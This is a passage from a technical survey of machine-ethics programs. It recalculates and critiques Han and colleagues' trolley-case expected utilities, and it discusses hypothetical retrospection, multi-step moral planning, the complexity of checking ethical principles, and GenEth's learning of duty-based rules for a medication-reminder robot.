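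Han and colleagues use the case to show that the right choice depends on how uncertain the agent is. If people who get help die with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, the probability of five deaths rises to 0.254, so watching scores 1.27 deaths and the agent throws the switch. But expected deaths rise only from 3.2 to 3.8, and both are well above one. Even if everyone who got help survived, two of the five would die on average because they got none. In this model, then, throwing the switch saves lives on average whatever the chance of surviving with help.

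To fix this, the program can compute the probability that one person dies and multiply it by five. This gives the correct average number of deaths even if the deaths are not independent. The original rule would be correct only if the five lived or died together, since all five would then die with probability 0.64.

### The revised Footbridge case

The revised Footbridge case has more sources of uncertainty. Ian can shove a man off the bridge, hoping the man will land near a switch, survive and turn the trolley onto an empty side track. If the man lands on the track instead, he will die, but his body may stop the trolley. If he survives, he may take revenge on Ian. As before, the five may help each other off the track.

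Han and colleagues report the expected utilities for eleven combinations of probabilities. In the first row of their results, the man lands near the switch with probability 0.7 and dies there with probability 0.5. His body stops the trolley with probability 0.4 if he lands on the track. He takes revenge with probability 0.01 if he survives, and people on the track who get help die with probability 0.4. The reported expected utilities are −0.8404 for watching and −0.7567 for shoving, so Ian shoves the man.

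The score for shoving comes from five terms. The number 0.168 is the probability that all five people on the track die.

| What happens after the shove | Probability in the program | Utility | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| He lands on the track and stops the trolley | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | −1 | −0.1200 |
| He lands on the track, the trolley goes on and the five die | 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.168 = 0.0303 | −6 | −0.1815 |
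| He lands near the switch, survives and turns the trolley | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| He dies near the switch and the five die | 0.5 × 0.168 = 0.0840 | −5 | −0.4202 |
| He survives and takes revenge | 0.35 × 0.01 = 0.0035 | −10 | −0.0350 |
| Total | | | −0.7567 |

Watching has a single term, 0.168 × −5 = −0.8404.

### Three faults in the results

Some of the published figures do not follow from the printed program. The corrected figures below are recalculated from Han and colleagues' program and probabilities.

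The first problem is the 0.168 probability of five deaths. The printed program gives people a 3/5 chance of getting help, which makes this probability 0.107, as in the Bystander case. All eleven rows instead fit a 1/2 chance of getting help. The line with 3/5 may have been missing when the rows were computed, in which case P-log would assume 1/2 by default. With 3/5, watching scores −0.537 and shoving −0.539, so Ian watches.

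The second fault is in the fourth term of the table. This term should use the probability that the man lands near the switch *and* dies, which is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The program uses the probability that he dies *given* that he lands there, which is 0.5. The probabilities of the four possible outcomes of the fall are therefore 0.12, 0.18, 0.35 and 0.5, which add up to 1.15 instead of 1.

The third fault is in the sixth row, where the man lands near the switch with probability 0.9 and dies there with probability 0.5. People who get help die with probability 0.2, and the printed probability of revenge is 0.01. The published score for shoving is −1.1624, which requires a revenge probability of 0.2. With the printed 0.01, the score is about −0.307, which is better than the −0.389 for watching, so Ian shoves the man.

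| Row | Version | Watching | Shoving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As published | −0.840 | −0.757 | Shove |
| 1 | Help probability 3/5 | −0.537 | −0.539 | Watch |
| 1 | Joint probability | −0.840 | −0.631 | Shove |
| 1 | Both corrections | −0.537 | −0.459 | Shove |
| 2 | As published | −0.389 | −0.433 | Watch |
| 2 | Joint probability | −0.389 | −0.375 | Shove |
| 2 | Both corrections | −0.190 | −0.263 | Watch |
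| 6 | As published | −0.389 | −1.162 | Watch |
| 6 | Revenge probability 0.01 | −0.389 | −0.307 | Shove |

The second row has the same settings as the first, except that people who get help die with probability 0.2. Han and colleagues conclude from these two rows that Ian is more likely to watch if he thinks the five can save themselves. Each of the first two corrections changes one of the choices, but applying both corrections restores both choices.

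Han and colleagues wrongly take the change from shoving to watching between the fifth and sixth rows as evidence that Ian holds back when the man is likelier to die. The man's probability of dying near the switch rises from 0.1 in the fifth row to 0.5 in the sixth, and the other printed settings are the same. With the printed chance of revenge, though, Ian shoves him in both rows. The higher risk lowers the score for shoving from −0.188 to −0.307, but by the program's arithmetic the risk would have to exceed about 0.77 before Ian chose to watch.

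The program also repeats the error from the Bystander case by counting deaths on the track only when all five people die. It also omits the shoved man's death if he dies near the switch, so six deaths score −5. Counting every death and using the printed 3/5 gives −3.2 for watching and −2.38 for shoving in the first row, and −2.6 and −2.06 in the second. Ian then shoves the man in both rows, and the contrast between them disappears.

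### Ian's fear of revenge

The agent counts its own safety in the same sum as the deaths. Revenge on Ian has a utility of −10, twice that of five deaths. In the last row of the results, the man is certain to land near the switch, survive and turn the trolley if Ian shoves him, so nobody would die, whereas all five die if Ian watches. But shoving carries a 0.6 chance of revenge, so it scores −6 against −5 for watching, and Ian chooses to watch.

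Han and colleagues accept this result, writing that "the decision maker's benefit and safety precede other factors". This may correctly predict what a frightened man would do, but it is odd as a moral judgment, especially since they suggest that a jury could use the same analysis to evaluate Ian's action. If Ian's death in revenge counted as one death, like anyone else's, shoving would score −0.6 and Ian would save the five. A programmer who wanted the agent to consider its own safety could put it in a separate preference that applies only when the moral scores are equal.

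*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) raises a similar objection to work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Maximising expected reward does not make behaviour moral unless the reward measures something moral. The same applies to an expected utility that a programmer writes down, even if it is calculated correctly.

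### Bans when the facts are uncertain

The revised Footbridge program has no ban on intentional killing, so its choices depend only on expected utility. Han and colleagues discuss permissibility separately. They think double effect still forbids the shove because Ian uses the man as a means, but that triple effect permits it because Ian hopes the man will survive to throw the switch and so does not intend his death.

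Uncertainty doesn't excuse the agent in the same way in Loop Track. If the man on the loop might notice the trolley and escape, Ned can't be sure that throwing the switch will save the five. Han and colleagues argue that Ned would still intend to use the man as a means, since he would have no reason to throw the switch without some hope that the trolley would hit the man.

An outside judge may also be unsure what the agent did. In another of their cases, a man has died on the side track, and Ian was seen on the bridge, but nobody saw a shove. The program gives the probability that Ian shoved him intentionally, depending on whether Ian was running and whether the bridge was slippery:

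| Ian was running | The bridge was slippery | Probability of an intentional shove |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.97 |
| No | Yes | 0.45 |
| Yes | No | 0.55 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.05 |

The jury can return "guilty beyond reasonable doubt" if the probability is above 0.95, and "not guilty" if it is below 0.6. Running and a slippery bridge each have a prior probability of 0.4. If the jury learns only that the bridge was slippery, the probability is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.29, so the jury acquits. If it learns only that the bridge was dry, the probability is about 0.8, and it can return neither verdict. Han and colleagues interpret this as a need for more evidence, though a criminal court that could get no more would have to acquit.

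Saptawijaya and Pereira later connected this program to Scanlon's contractualism. Once everyone has accepted a standard of proof, each side can present evidence, and new evidence can defeat the grounds for an earlier verdict. Someone had to supply the four probabilities, like the labels in the first trolley programs, because the program doesn't infer Ian's intention from his actions.

The 0.95 also points to a general difficulty with bans. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) describe this difficulty in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, following the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A ban that applies whenever there is any chance of breaking a rule forbids too much, since almost any act has some chance of harming someone. If the ban applies only above a certain probability, somebody has to choose the limit. Letting the limit rise with the expected benefit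 could turn the ban into an elaborate form of utilitarianism.

### Defending a decision after each outcome

Hansson also objects to expected utility because it requires measuring goods on a single scale, which may not exist. Suppose someone can take an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. The holiday is clearly worth more than the apple, but nobody can say how many apples it is worth, and 1,001 apples may be no more tempting than 1,000.

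His alternative is hypothetical retrospection. The agent imagines each way an action could turn out and asks whether, looking back from that outcome, it could still defend the action given what it knew when it chose. Tossing the coin is the better choice because someone who loses can still point to the good chance of a holiday, while someone who takes the apple gave up that chance for very little.

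Kolker and colleagues turned this into a program in 2023. For each moral principle, it compares every outcome of one action with every outcome of the other. An outcome is open to an objection if it violates the principle when the other outcome does not, and if its action is more likely to violate the principle than the other action. For utilitarianism, an outcome is open to an objection if the other outcome has higher utility and the other action has higher expected utility. The acceptability of an action is the total probability of its outcomes that face no objection, and the agent chooses the action with the highest acceptability.

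In the revised Bystander case, the agent might throw the switch when all five would have got off the track anyway. One might object that the man died for nothing, but this objection fails because the agent can reply that it expected 3.2 deaths from watching. Throwing the switch therefore has an acceptability of 1. If the agent watches and two or more people die, it has no such reply. The probability that at most one person dies is 0.06, so watching has an acceptability of 0.06.

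Kolker and colleagues tested their program on a university library system that decides whether to recommend a book to a student who has started revising the night before a test. The system's loan records show that all the other students borrowed the same book. If the system recommends it, the student reads it with probability 0.6, and passes with probability 0.7 after reading it or 0.3 otherwise. The student's chance of passing is therefore 0.54 with a recommendation and 0.3 without one. There is also a 0.05 chance that the other students find out how the system used their data.

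| What counts | Result | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Passing (+1) | Expected utility 0.54 with a recommendation, 0.3 without | Recommend |
| Passing (+1), others finding out (−1) | Expected utility 0.49 with a recommendation, 0.3 without | Recommend |
| Passing (+1), others finding out (−5) | Expected utility 0.29 with a recommendation, 0.3 without | Don't recommend |
| Passing (+1), a ban on misusing data | Acceptability 0 with a recommendation, 0.3 without | Don't recommend |

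The first three choices necessarily match those of an ordinary expected-utility calculation. Suppose one action has a higher expected utility than any other. That expected utility is an answer to every utilitarian objection to the action, so the action's acceptability is 1. Any other action has a lower expected utility, so at least one of its outcomes must be worse than one of the best action's outcomes. The objection to that outcome has no answer, so the other action's acceptability is below 1. With a single utilitarian scale, the procedure therefore leaves the choice unchanged and adds a readable justification for it.

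For goods on different scales, Kolker and colleagues let the programmer put utilities into classes, where anything in a higher class counts for immeasurably more than anything in a lower one. A holiday can go in a higher class than an apple, so the programmer doesn't have to decide how many apples a holiday is worth. But this lexicographic ordering applies however small the chance is. As they point out, an agent would give up a free apple every day for an extremely small chance of the holiday. If discovery of the data misuse were in a higher class than passing the test, the library would withhold the book even if the chance of discovery were one in a million.

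The last row of the table combines two moral theories. Recommending the book always misuses data, so every outcome of a recommendation faces an objection. Not recommending it never misuses data, but the student then fails with probability 0.7, which faces the utilitarian objection. The student passes with probability 0.3, and that outcome is acceptable. Not recommending the book is therefore the better choice, since it has a 0.3 probability of an acceptable outcome and recommending it has none. This would hold even if the student had only a 1% chance of passing alone. Although the two theories have equal standing, a ban is almost absolute when one action is certain to break it and the other is certain not to.

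The agent can also work with vague probabilities. The program accepts words such as "probable" and converts them to ranges that the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent proposed, so "probable" means 75%, give or take 12 points. This helps when nobody has an exact figure, but ranges this wide wouldn't settle a choice as close as 0.29 against 0.3.

### Planning when the theories disagree too

The 2023 program receives every possible outcome as part of its input. The 2025 planner by Kolker and colleagues generates the outcomes from a model in which each action leads to new situations with given probabilities. Each moral theory has its own way of evaluating what happens, such as adding up numbers for utilitarianism or recording which duties the agent has broken for a theory of duties. The planner searches for plans that may be best under at least one theory, then uses hypothetical retrospection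 to choose among them.

Hal's choice between waiting for insulin and taking Carla's shows why it matters how objections are handled. If he applied the 2023 procedure with both utilitarianism and the absolute ban on breaking the law, waiting would have an acceptability of 0.16, because he would die with a probability of 0.84 and his death would raise a utilitarian objection. Taking the insulin would have an acceptability of 0, because it would break the law in every outcome. Hal would therefore wait, although waiting is the more dangerous choice.

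The 2025 planner can avoid this result by ranking utilitarianism above the ban. But it also chose stealing in the longer version of the case, where the ban had equal rank, so designers need to check how an agent combines objections as well as how it ranks the theories.

### Choosing by the worst outcome

An agent that has no probabilities can use maximin, a rule that chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. *MET* (2026), a method for moral reasoning with language models, includes expected value and maximin among five ways for a model to handle moral uncertainty. Its prompt describes maximin as choosing what "leads to the least harmful outcome". This leaves out the word "worst", so a model could read it as advice to choose the action with the best possible outcome, which reflects the opposite attitude to risk.

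In the revised Bystander case, maximin gives the right answer without any arithmetic. The worst outcome is five deaths if the agent watches and one if it throws the switch, so it throws the switch. In the revised Footbridge case, the worst outcome is six deaths if Ian shoves the man, because the man and all five people on the track may die, and five if he watches, so he watches. With the printed probabilities, six people die with probability 0.057 if Ian shoves the man, and five die with probability 0.107 if he watches. Maximin doesn't take into account this difference or the average number of deaths, which is lower for shoving (2.35 against 3.2).

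Comparing worst cases can also fail to distinguish between actions. Grandi, Lorini and Parker's *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (2023) studies agents that don't know what others will do. In its example, a childcare robot called Rob has some toys to share between two children, Adam and Beth. The agents have three values, in order of importance: each child should end up with a toy, nobody should take a toy from anyone else, and the children should have equal numbers of toys.

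A pessimistic Rob compares his plans by the worst that could happen under each. Whatever Rob plans, Adam could block his every move by grabbing at the same toy, and Beth could move toys to violate as many values as possible. The worst outcome is therefore the same for every plan, including one in which Rob takes toys from the children. Grandi and colleagues prove that this happens whenever every plan can lead to the worst possible result.

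Judging plans by their best outcomes has the opposite weakness. If several agents could empty a bin, the best outcome of doing nothing is that another agent empties it, which is as good as the best outcome of emptying it oneself.

Grandi and colleagues propose that agents also consider what they could be blamed for. An agent is actively to blame if its plan guarantees a violation whatever the others do. It is passively to blame if, given what the others do, it could have prevented a violation by choosing differently. Under a rule against taking toys, Rob is to blame in both senses if he takes a toy from Adam, but he is not to blame if he takes nothing, even if Beth breaks the rule. This gives him a reason to take nothing, although the worst outcome of doing so is no better than that of taking the toy.

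They leave open how to combine blame for several values into a ranking of plans. The combination would need to include passive blame, because someone else could still empty the bin, so an agent that avoided only active blame would have no reason to empty it.

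## Comparing courses of action several steps ahead

An agent that compares only the immediate results of its actions can miss what each action makes possible later. Pereira and Han illustrate this with a wartime general called David, who must decide which of two cities to defend.

### The general's choice

City A has 1,000 inhabitants and city B has 2,000, and David doesn't have the resources to save both. The next day he will have a good opportunity to attack an enemy city, either a small one or a big one. Attacking the small city gives him a 0.01 chance of winning the war, and attacking the big one gives him a 0.9 chance. The attack on the big city is an option only if someone who knows a secret about the enemy is still alive. That person is John, who lives in city A. In simplified form, the main rules are:

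```
save_men(N) <- save(C), population(C,N).
alive(john) <- save(a).
expect(small_city).
expect(big_city) <- alive(john).
pr(win,0.01) <- small_city.
pr(win,0.9) <- big_city.
```

If David looks only one step ahead, he applies an a posteriori preference for saving more people and defends city B. John dies, and the next day David can attack only the small city.

If he looks two steps ahead, he compares evolutions. An evolution is a sequence of candidate decisions, one for each step, and all the evolutions of a given length form a tree that branches wherever the agent has more than one candidate decision. David's tree has three:

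| First day | Second day | People saved | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save city A | Attack the big city | 1,000 | 0.9 |
| Save city A | Attack the small city | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Save city B | Attack the small city | 2,000 | 0.01 |

A preference between evolutions then decides:

```
Ei <<< Ej <- holds_in_evol(pr(win,P),Ei),
             holds_in_evol(pr(win,Q),Ej), P > Q.
```

The condition `holds_in_evol` checks what follows at the last step of an evolution, again without assuming any further action. The rule eliminates the two evolutions with a 0.01 chance of winning, so David saves city A.

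A one-step rule would give the same answer if the programmer counted John as 5,000 people, but then the programmer, rather than the agent, would have worked out the later consequences.

### Which decisions last

The program's calculations for the second day depend on which of the first day's decisions still hold. Pereira and Han distinguish three kinds of commitment. A hard commitment is irreversible, so the program treats it as a fact at every later step. An ongoing commitment holds until the agent decides the opposite. A temporary commitment lapses after one step, but the program keeps a dated record of it.

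The example of a traveller whose mother falls ill shows the difference between an ongoing commitment and a hard one. If he has money, he buys a flexible ticket, which is an ongoing commitment, and he can cancel it when he hears the news. If he has just bought a car, he can afford only a cheap, non-refundable ticket. This is a hard commitment, so he loses the money if he stays at home.

Saving a city is an ongoing commitment in David's program, which is why John is still alive on the second day. But the shortage of resources applies only on the first day, and no rule records that an undefended city falls. The printed rules therefore seem to allow a fourth evolution, which Pereira and Han don't list. David saves city B, then on the second day assumes that he saves city A as well, so that John is alive for the attack on the big city. Making the defence of a city a hard commitment would prevent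 this, because the program would also make permanent the decision not to save city A.

### Preferences over histories

Under the rule about winning the war, the agent judges an evolution by its final state. Pereira and Han also let the agent prefer evolutions based on what happens along the way, such as how often an action occurs or which of two actions comes first.

In their example, a football fan has five days to finish a project that needs two days of work. There is a match on the second and third days, and he always watches. He will work on two of the other three days and spend the remaining one at the beach or the cinema, which gives six possible evolutions. He first asks for as many beach days as possible, which leaves three. Then he asks to go to the beach right after a day of football, which leaves one: work, football, football, beach, work.

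The same kind of preference could matter morally. For example, two plans might both end with a robot inside someone's house with the owner's permission, but in one the robot asks before it enters and in the other it asks afterwards. An agent with preferences over histories can distinguish these plans, but one that compares only final results can't unless the program keeps a lasting record of the unauthorised entry.

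### The other thousand lives

David's program still contains the preference for saving more people, but it has no effect when he looks two steps ahead. The system ignores all one-step preferences during look-ahead because they could rule out a course of action that looks bad at first but turns out well. Here, the preference would rule out saving city A on the first day, which would also eliminate the evolution with the 0.9 chance of winning.

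Ignoring the preference on the first day makes sense, but the system never applies it later either, so the extra 1,000 people in city B don't enter the comparison. David would still save city A if city B had two million inhabitants, or if attacking the big city raised his chance of winning only from 0.01 to 0.02.

One more rule would bring the lives back:

```
Ei <<< Ej <- holds_in_evol(save_men(Ni),Ei),
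             holds_in_evol(save_men(Nj),Ej), Ni > Nj.
```

The number of people saved is still derivable at the last step because the commitment to save the city is ongoing. But if the rule about this number ranks below the rule about winning, it only breaks ties, and David still saves city A regardless of how many people each choice saves. If it ranks above, he saves city B, as he did when he looked one step ahead.

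To weigh the two considerations against each other, David needs a single score. Suppose winning the war would save 5,000 lives:

```
Ei <<< Ej <- holds_in_evol(save_men(Ni),Ei),
             holds_in_evol(pr(win,Pi),Ei),
             holds_in_evol(save_men(Nj),Ej),
             holds_in_evol(pr(win,Pj),Ej),
             Ni + 5000*Pi > Nj + 5000*Pj.
```

Saving city A and attacking the big city now scores 1,000 + 4,500 = 5,500, against 2,000 + 50 = 2,050 for saving city B. David saves city A, but this time his choice depends on the numbers. If winning would save fewer than about 1,124 lives, he would save city B.

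The program also treats the next day's opportunity as certain. If a victory is valued at 5,000 lives and David had no chance of winning without this opportunity, the opportunity would have to be at least 22% likely to justify giving up 1,000 people. Immediate losses are usually easier to predict than later gains, so an agent that looks ahead without discounting for this will make sacrifices too readily.

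### Judging whole plans

Automated planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, faces the same problem. Lindner and colleagues point out that a utilitarian who judged each action separately could never accept a temporary loss, even one necessary for a much larger gain. They therefore apply moral principles to the whole plan.

In this model, every action and every fact has a number for how good or bad it is. The value of a plan is the sum of the values of the facts that hold at the end. In the switch case, the man counts +1 if he is alive and −1 if he is dead, and the five count +5 or −5. Pulling the lever has a value of 0 as an action. It leaves the five alive and the man dead, so the plan has a value of 5 − 1 = 4. Doing nothing has a value of 1 − 5 = −4.

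| Principle | What a permissible plan must satisfy | Pull the lever | Do nothing | Complexity of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | No action is bad in itself | Permissible | Permissible | Polynomial time |
| Utilitarianism | No reachable outcome has a higher total | Permissible | Impermissible | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | Leaving out some of the actions would not remove any harm | Impermissible | Permissible | co-NP-complete |
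| Double effect | Its five conditions, including that no harm is a means | Permissible | Impermissible | co-NP-complete |

To check the do-no-harm principle, the program has to consider leaving out any combination of actions, and a plan with 20 actions has more than a million combinations. The plan is impermissible if leaving out any one of these combinations removes a harm, so showing that it is permissible means ruling out all of them. Lindner and colleagues prove that this check is hard by turning a standard logic puzzle into a plan. Each variable in the puzzle has an action that makes it true, and leaving the action out makes it false. The harm is avoidable exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast way to check for avoidable harm would also be a fast way to solve every such puzzle.

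Utilitarianism is harder still to check, because a completely different plan may lead to a better outcome, and that plan may be far too long to write down. Lindner and colleagues show that checking whether a plan leads to the best outcome can be as hard as deciding whether a planning problem has any solution.

The do-no-harm principle counts only harms that remain at the end of a plan, so a robot could injure someone, treat the injury, and still satisfy it. Lindner and colleagues suggest adding a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true. The principle already forbids a plan in which a robot frees a trapped man and then locks him in again. Although he ends up no worse off than at the start, he would have stayed free without the second action.

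### Values that apply along the way

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) avoids the need for such markers by writing values in temporal logic, so a value can apply to the whole course of a plan. For example, an agent can have the value "if the weather is cold, close external doors immediately after opening them". The agent ranks its values by priority and compares plans lexicographically.

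Their example is a hospital robot that delivers blood and finds people blocking its way. It can ask them to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which annoys them and is dangerous near the operating theatre. Its most important value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. It also has two desires, to reach its destination and to do so without delay.

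A setting called the degree of morality determines where the desires rank among the values. At level 3 they come last, at level 2 they come between safety and politeness, and at level 1 they come first.

| Where the robot is | Level | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the theatre | 3 | Ask |
| Away from the theatre | 2 | Sound the horn |
| Near the theatre | 2 | Ask |
| Near the theatre | 1 | Sound the horn |

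Grandi and colleagues would exclude level 1 for this robot, so that its desires never outrank safety. They suggest level 2 for an urgent delivery to an operation in progress. The setting's name is misleading in that case, since a patient's need for blood is a moral reason to hurry, and acting on it hardly makes the robot less moral. Adding the patient's survival as a value would describe the choice better.

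They prove that comparing two given plans takes only polynomial time. The program simulates both, checks which values each satisfies, and finds the highest priority at which they differ. It can therefore quickly explain why it chose its plan over one that a person suggests. But determining whether a better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, as is determining whether the robot faces a dilemma, meaning that no plan satisfies all its values. An agent may therefore be able to defend its plan against every alternative people suggest, even if it has missed the best one.

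Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less suited to values that a plan can satisfy to different degrees. In David's choice, for example, "save people" would be true of both cities, so the programmer would have to write separate values such as "save at least 1,000" and "save at least 2,000".

### A detour that costs a life

Some new systems still look only a short way ahead. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares five agents that control a rescue vehicle in a simulated disaster area. A user sends the vehicle to pick up a victim, John, before a deadline. On the way, it detects another victim, Sheila.

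The utilitarian agent adds 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board, and subtracts 100 for each death, plus points for time and exposure to hazards. It compares its current score with the score it would have just after picking up Sheila. If the detour takes six units of time and crosses no hazards, the score rises by 50 − 6 = 44, so the agent takes the detour. If John's deadline then passes and he dies, the score falls by 100, but the agent didn't account for this because its comparison ended at Sheila's pickup.

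Another agent combines this calculation with a rule against entering hazardous areas. It takes a safer route to Sheila and also loses John. The agent that Muñoz-Avila and colleagues call "dutiful" first checks whether it could still reach John after the detour. Since it couldn't, it goes to John, then picks up a third victim, Max. In their simulations, the dutiful agent kept a high success rate on its assigned rescues and still helped other victims when it could.

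Checking the commitment corrects the utilitarian agent's short-sightedness, but it also adds a moral judgment. The dutiful agent would have to refuse a detour that saved two people if John would die as a result. A utilitarian agent that looked ahead to the end of the mission would count John's death but might still take the detour.

*Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) leaves such judgments to a person. A language model turns general principles, such as beneficence or privacy, into rules for a particular planning problem. The user corrects the rules and rates the importance of each ethical feature from 1 to 5. The system converts these into action costs for an ordinary planner, then shows the resulting plan next to one made without the rules. The user can see what the rules changed, but not whether there is a third plan that neither search considered.

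### Which branches can the agent skip?

The number of evolutions grows exponentially with the number of steps. With three candidate decisions at each step, there are 59,049 evolutions after ten steps and about 3.5 billion after twenty. Pereira and Han admit that their tree can become very large because no one-step preference trims it. They suggest exploring the most promising branches first, or letting a few very important one-step preferences apply. The second suggestion brings back the original problem, since saving lives is surely one of David's most important preferences, and applying it would delete his best plan.

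Bans are safer for this purpose because, if an action is forbidden whatever comes later, the agent can drop every branch that contains it without losing a permissible plan. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) tested this with legal rules on a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The cube has to reach the opposite side without entering the centre cell. The planner looks up to three pushes ahead and drops any branch in which it predicts a violation.

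The cube stayed out of forbidden cells in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as without the rules. Many of the remaining violations could happen because the robot can mispredict where a push will send the cube. Adding a safety margin for perception errors raised the figure to 88.7%. Waldner and colleagues also tried an agent that kept the illegal branches but penalized each violation by half a cell's worth of progress, and it reached its goal far more often than it followed the rules.

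The ban on using harm as a means is harder to apply to an unfinished plan. When a plan has caused a death but hasn't yet reached its goal, the agent can't always tell whether the death is a means or a side effect, because that depends on how the rest of the plan reaches the goal.

An agent can also drop a branch if another branch dominates it and leads to the same situation at the same time. Both branches then have the same future options, so the worse one can't end up better, provided that values add up over time. David can't use this shortcut on the first day, because saving city A and saving city B lead to different situations. The shortcut also fails if the agent cares about the order of events, as with the robot that asks permission before entering.

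The 2025 planner by Kolker and colleagues, which also handles uncertain outcomes, uses this kind of pruning. In a version of the insulin case that divides 200 minutes into ten-minute steps, it still had to examine 243 of the 286 combinations of situation and time. This took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. However, Kolker and colleagues expect time and memory to grow exponentially, and they recommend the planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. They also warn that some other methods keep a shorter list of plans, which may omit the plan their own method would choose.

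Looking further ahead can also lead an agent to neglect its task. Kolker and colleagues give the example of a system that manages a company's investments and could keep donating to charity until the company goes bankrupt. They set a budget for each plan and let the plan's actions depend on the time, so the system can donate for a while and then return to its task.

Sometimes the agent can postpone part of the decision. Pereira and Lopes, in *Prospective Logic Agents*, let it keep several scenarios open, gather information, and look further into only the most interesting ones. Pereira and Han add that if an action belongs to every candidate decision, the agent can take it at once. In their example, a man needs a book from the library and money from one of three banks, all equally far from his home. He has to go to the library whichever bank he chooses, so he goes there first and finds that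 one bank is now the nearest. This works as long as the order doesn't matter, but if the banks closed at noon, he might leave the library too late to get the money.

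## Learning the preference rules from cases and from people

A programmer chose most of the preferences described so far, deciding, for example, that Sophie should compare deaths before guilt. A program can also learn its preferences from people's verdicts on particular cases. This is useful when people can tell which of two actions is better but can't state a general rule that explains their judgment.

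*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that learns this way. The program holds a dialogue with an ethicist, who enters cases and says which action is better in each.

### Duty profiles

GenEth represents an action as a list of numbers, one for each duty. A positive number means the action satisfies the duty, a negative number means it violates the duty, and zero means the duty is not involved. The program starts without any duties. The ethicist names a morally relevant feature, such as harm, and the program infers from the verdict whether the duty is to minimise or maximise it, then asks the ethicist to confirm.

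Each case compares two actions. GenEth subtracts the worse action's numbers from the better action's, which gives a positive example of "preferable to". Reversing the signs gives a negative example. GenEth then uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that derives logical rules from examples, to find a rule that accepts every positive example and no negative one.

A learned rule has one or more clauses, each of which sets a minimum difference on some of the duties. One action is preferable to another if at least one clause holds. The program begins with minimums so low that every comparison passes, then raises them until the negative examples fail. If this also excludes a positive example, the program adds a clause to cover it.

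### A patient refuses medicine

Their earlier paper, *GENETH* (2013), uses the example of a system that reminds patients to take their medicine. If a patient refuses, the system can notify an overseer or leave the patient alone.

In the first case, the patient will suffer harm without the medicine. Notifying the overseer satisfies the duty to minimise harm (+1) but violates the duty to respect the patient's autonomy (−1). Not notifying has the opposite scores. The ethicist prefers notifying, so the differences are 1 − (−1) = +2 on harm and −1 − 1 = −2 on autonomy. Here are the first three cases, with the better action's score minus the worse action's:

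| What the medicine would do | Better action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm | Notify | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Make the patient slightly more comfortable | Don't notify | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Remove debilitating symptoms | Notify | 0 | +4 | −2 |

The third case at first contradicted the second, because the ethicist had scored benefit as +1 or −1, which gave the two cases the same numbers but opposite verdicts. GenEth detects such contradictions and prompts the user to change a verdict, add a feature or widen a scale. The ethicist widened the benefit scale to run from −2 to +2.

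In a fourth case, the medicine again has only a small benefit, but the patient doesn't respond to the reminder at all. The ethicist prefers notifying, which contradicts the second case. This time the ethicist adds a feature, interaction with the patient, and the program learns its final rule:

```
harm >= 1
or interaction >= 1
or benefit >= 3
or (harm >= -1 and benefit >= -3
    and autonomy >= -1 and interaction >= -1)
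```

Each word stands for the difference between the two actions on that duty, so a positive number for harm means the first action does better at preventing it. In the fourth case, notifying scores 2 higher on interaction, which satisfies the second line. The last clause lets a refusal stand when only a small benefit is at stake.

Ross left the weighing of such duties to judgment, while GenEth looks for a rule that reproduces the judgments.

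Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, use such a rule to choose a care robot's next action. The robot ranks its possible actions, such as charging its battery or reminding a patient, and takes the highest-ranked one. For each medicine, an overseer enters the greatest harm that a missed dose could cause and how many hours that harm would take to occur. The robot adjusts the duty scores as time passes, so it can accept a patient's request to wait and later call a nurse. They built a prototype on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) ran the approach on a simulated and a real eldercare robot.

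### The test with five ethicists

Anderson and Anderson compared the program's answers with those of five ethicists on 28 questions about medication reminders, patients' treatment decisions, search and rescue, and driver assistance. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority of them agreed with it on every question. They disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment.

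One of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. However, 60% of the questions were training cases, where the rule is certain to return the verdict it learned. Agreement on these shows that other ethicists share the original verdicts, but only the remaining 11 questions test whether the rules extend to new cases. For driver assistance, two of the eight questions were new.

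### Cases unlike the training set

The medication rule gives a strange result in an easy case. Suppose a patient wants a medicine that would make them slightly more comfortable but can't open the bottle. Notifying someone has a small benefit and violates no duty, so it scores 2 higher than not notifying on benefit and the same on everything else. Under the last clause, notifying is preferable to not notifying, as it should be. But not notifying is also preferable to notifying, because a difference of −2 on benefit is above the minimum of −3. The robot therefore has to treat the two actions as tied.

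This happens because GenEth raises its minimums only as far as the training cases require, and none of those cases offered a benefit without a loss on another duty. A weighted sum with weights of 4 for harm, 3 for autonomy and 2 for benefit would also reproduce the first three verdicts, but it would favor notifying someone about the bottle. Anderson and Anderson rejected linear weights because they had proved in earlier work that such weights can't capture every relationship between duties. Even so, several rules can fit the same few cases and give different verdicts on the next one.

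These ties can also make the robot sort actions incorrectly. Suppose three actions score −2, 0 and 2 on benefit and are otherwise alike. The rule ties the first with the second and the second with the third, but ranks the third above the first. The learned relation is therefore not transitive, although Anderson and Anderson describe it that way, and a sort that compared only neighbouring actions could leave the worst of the three at the top.

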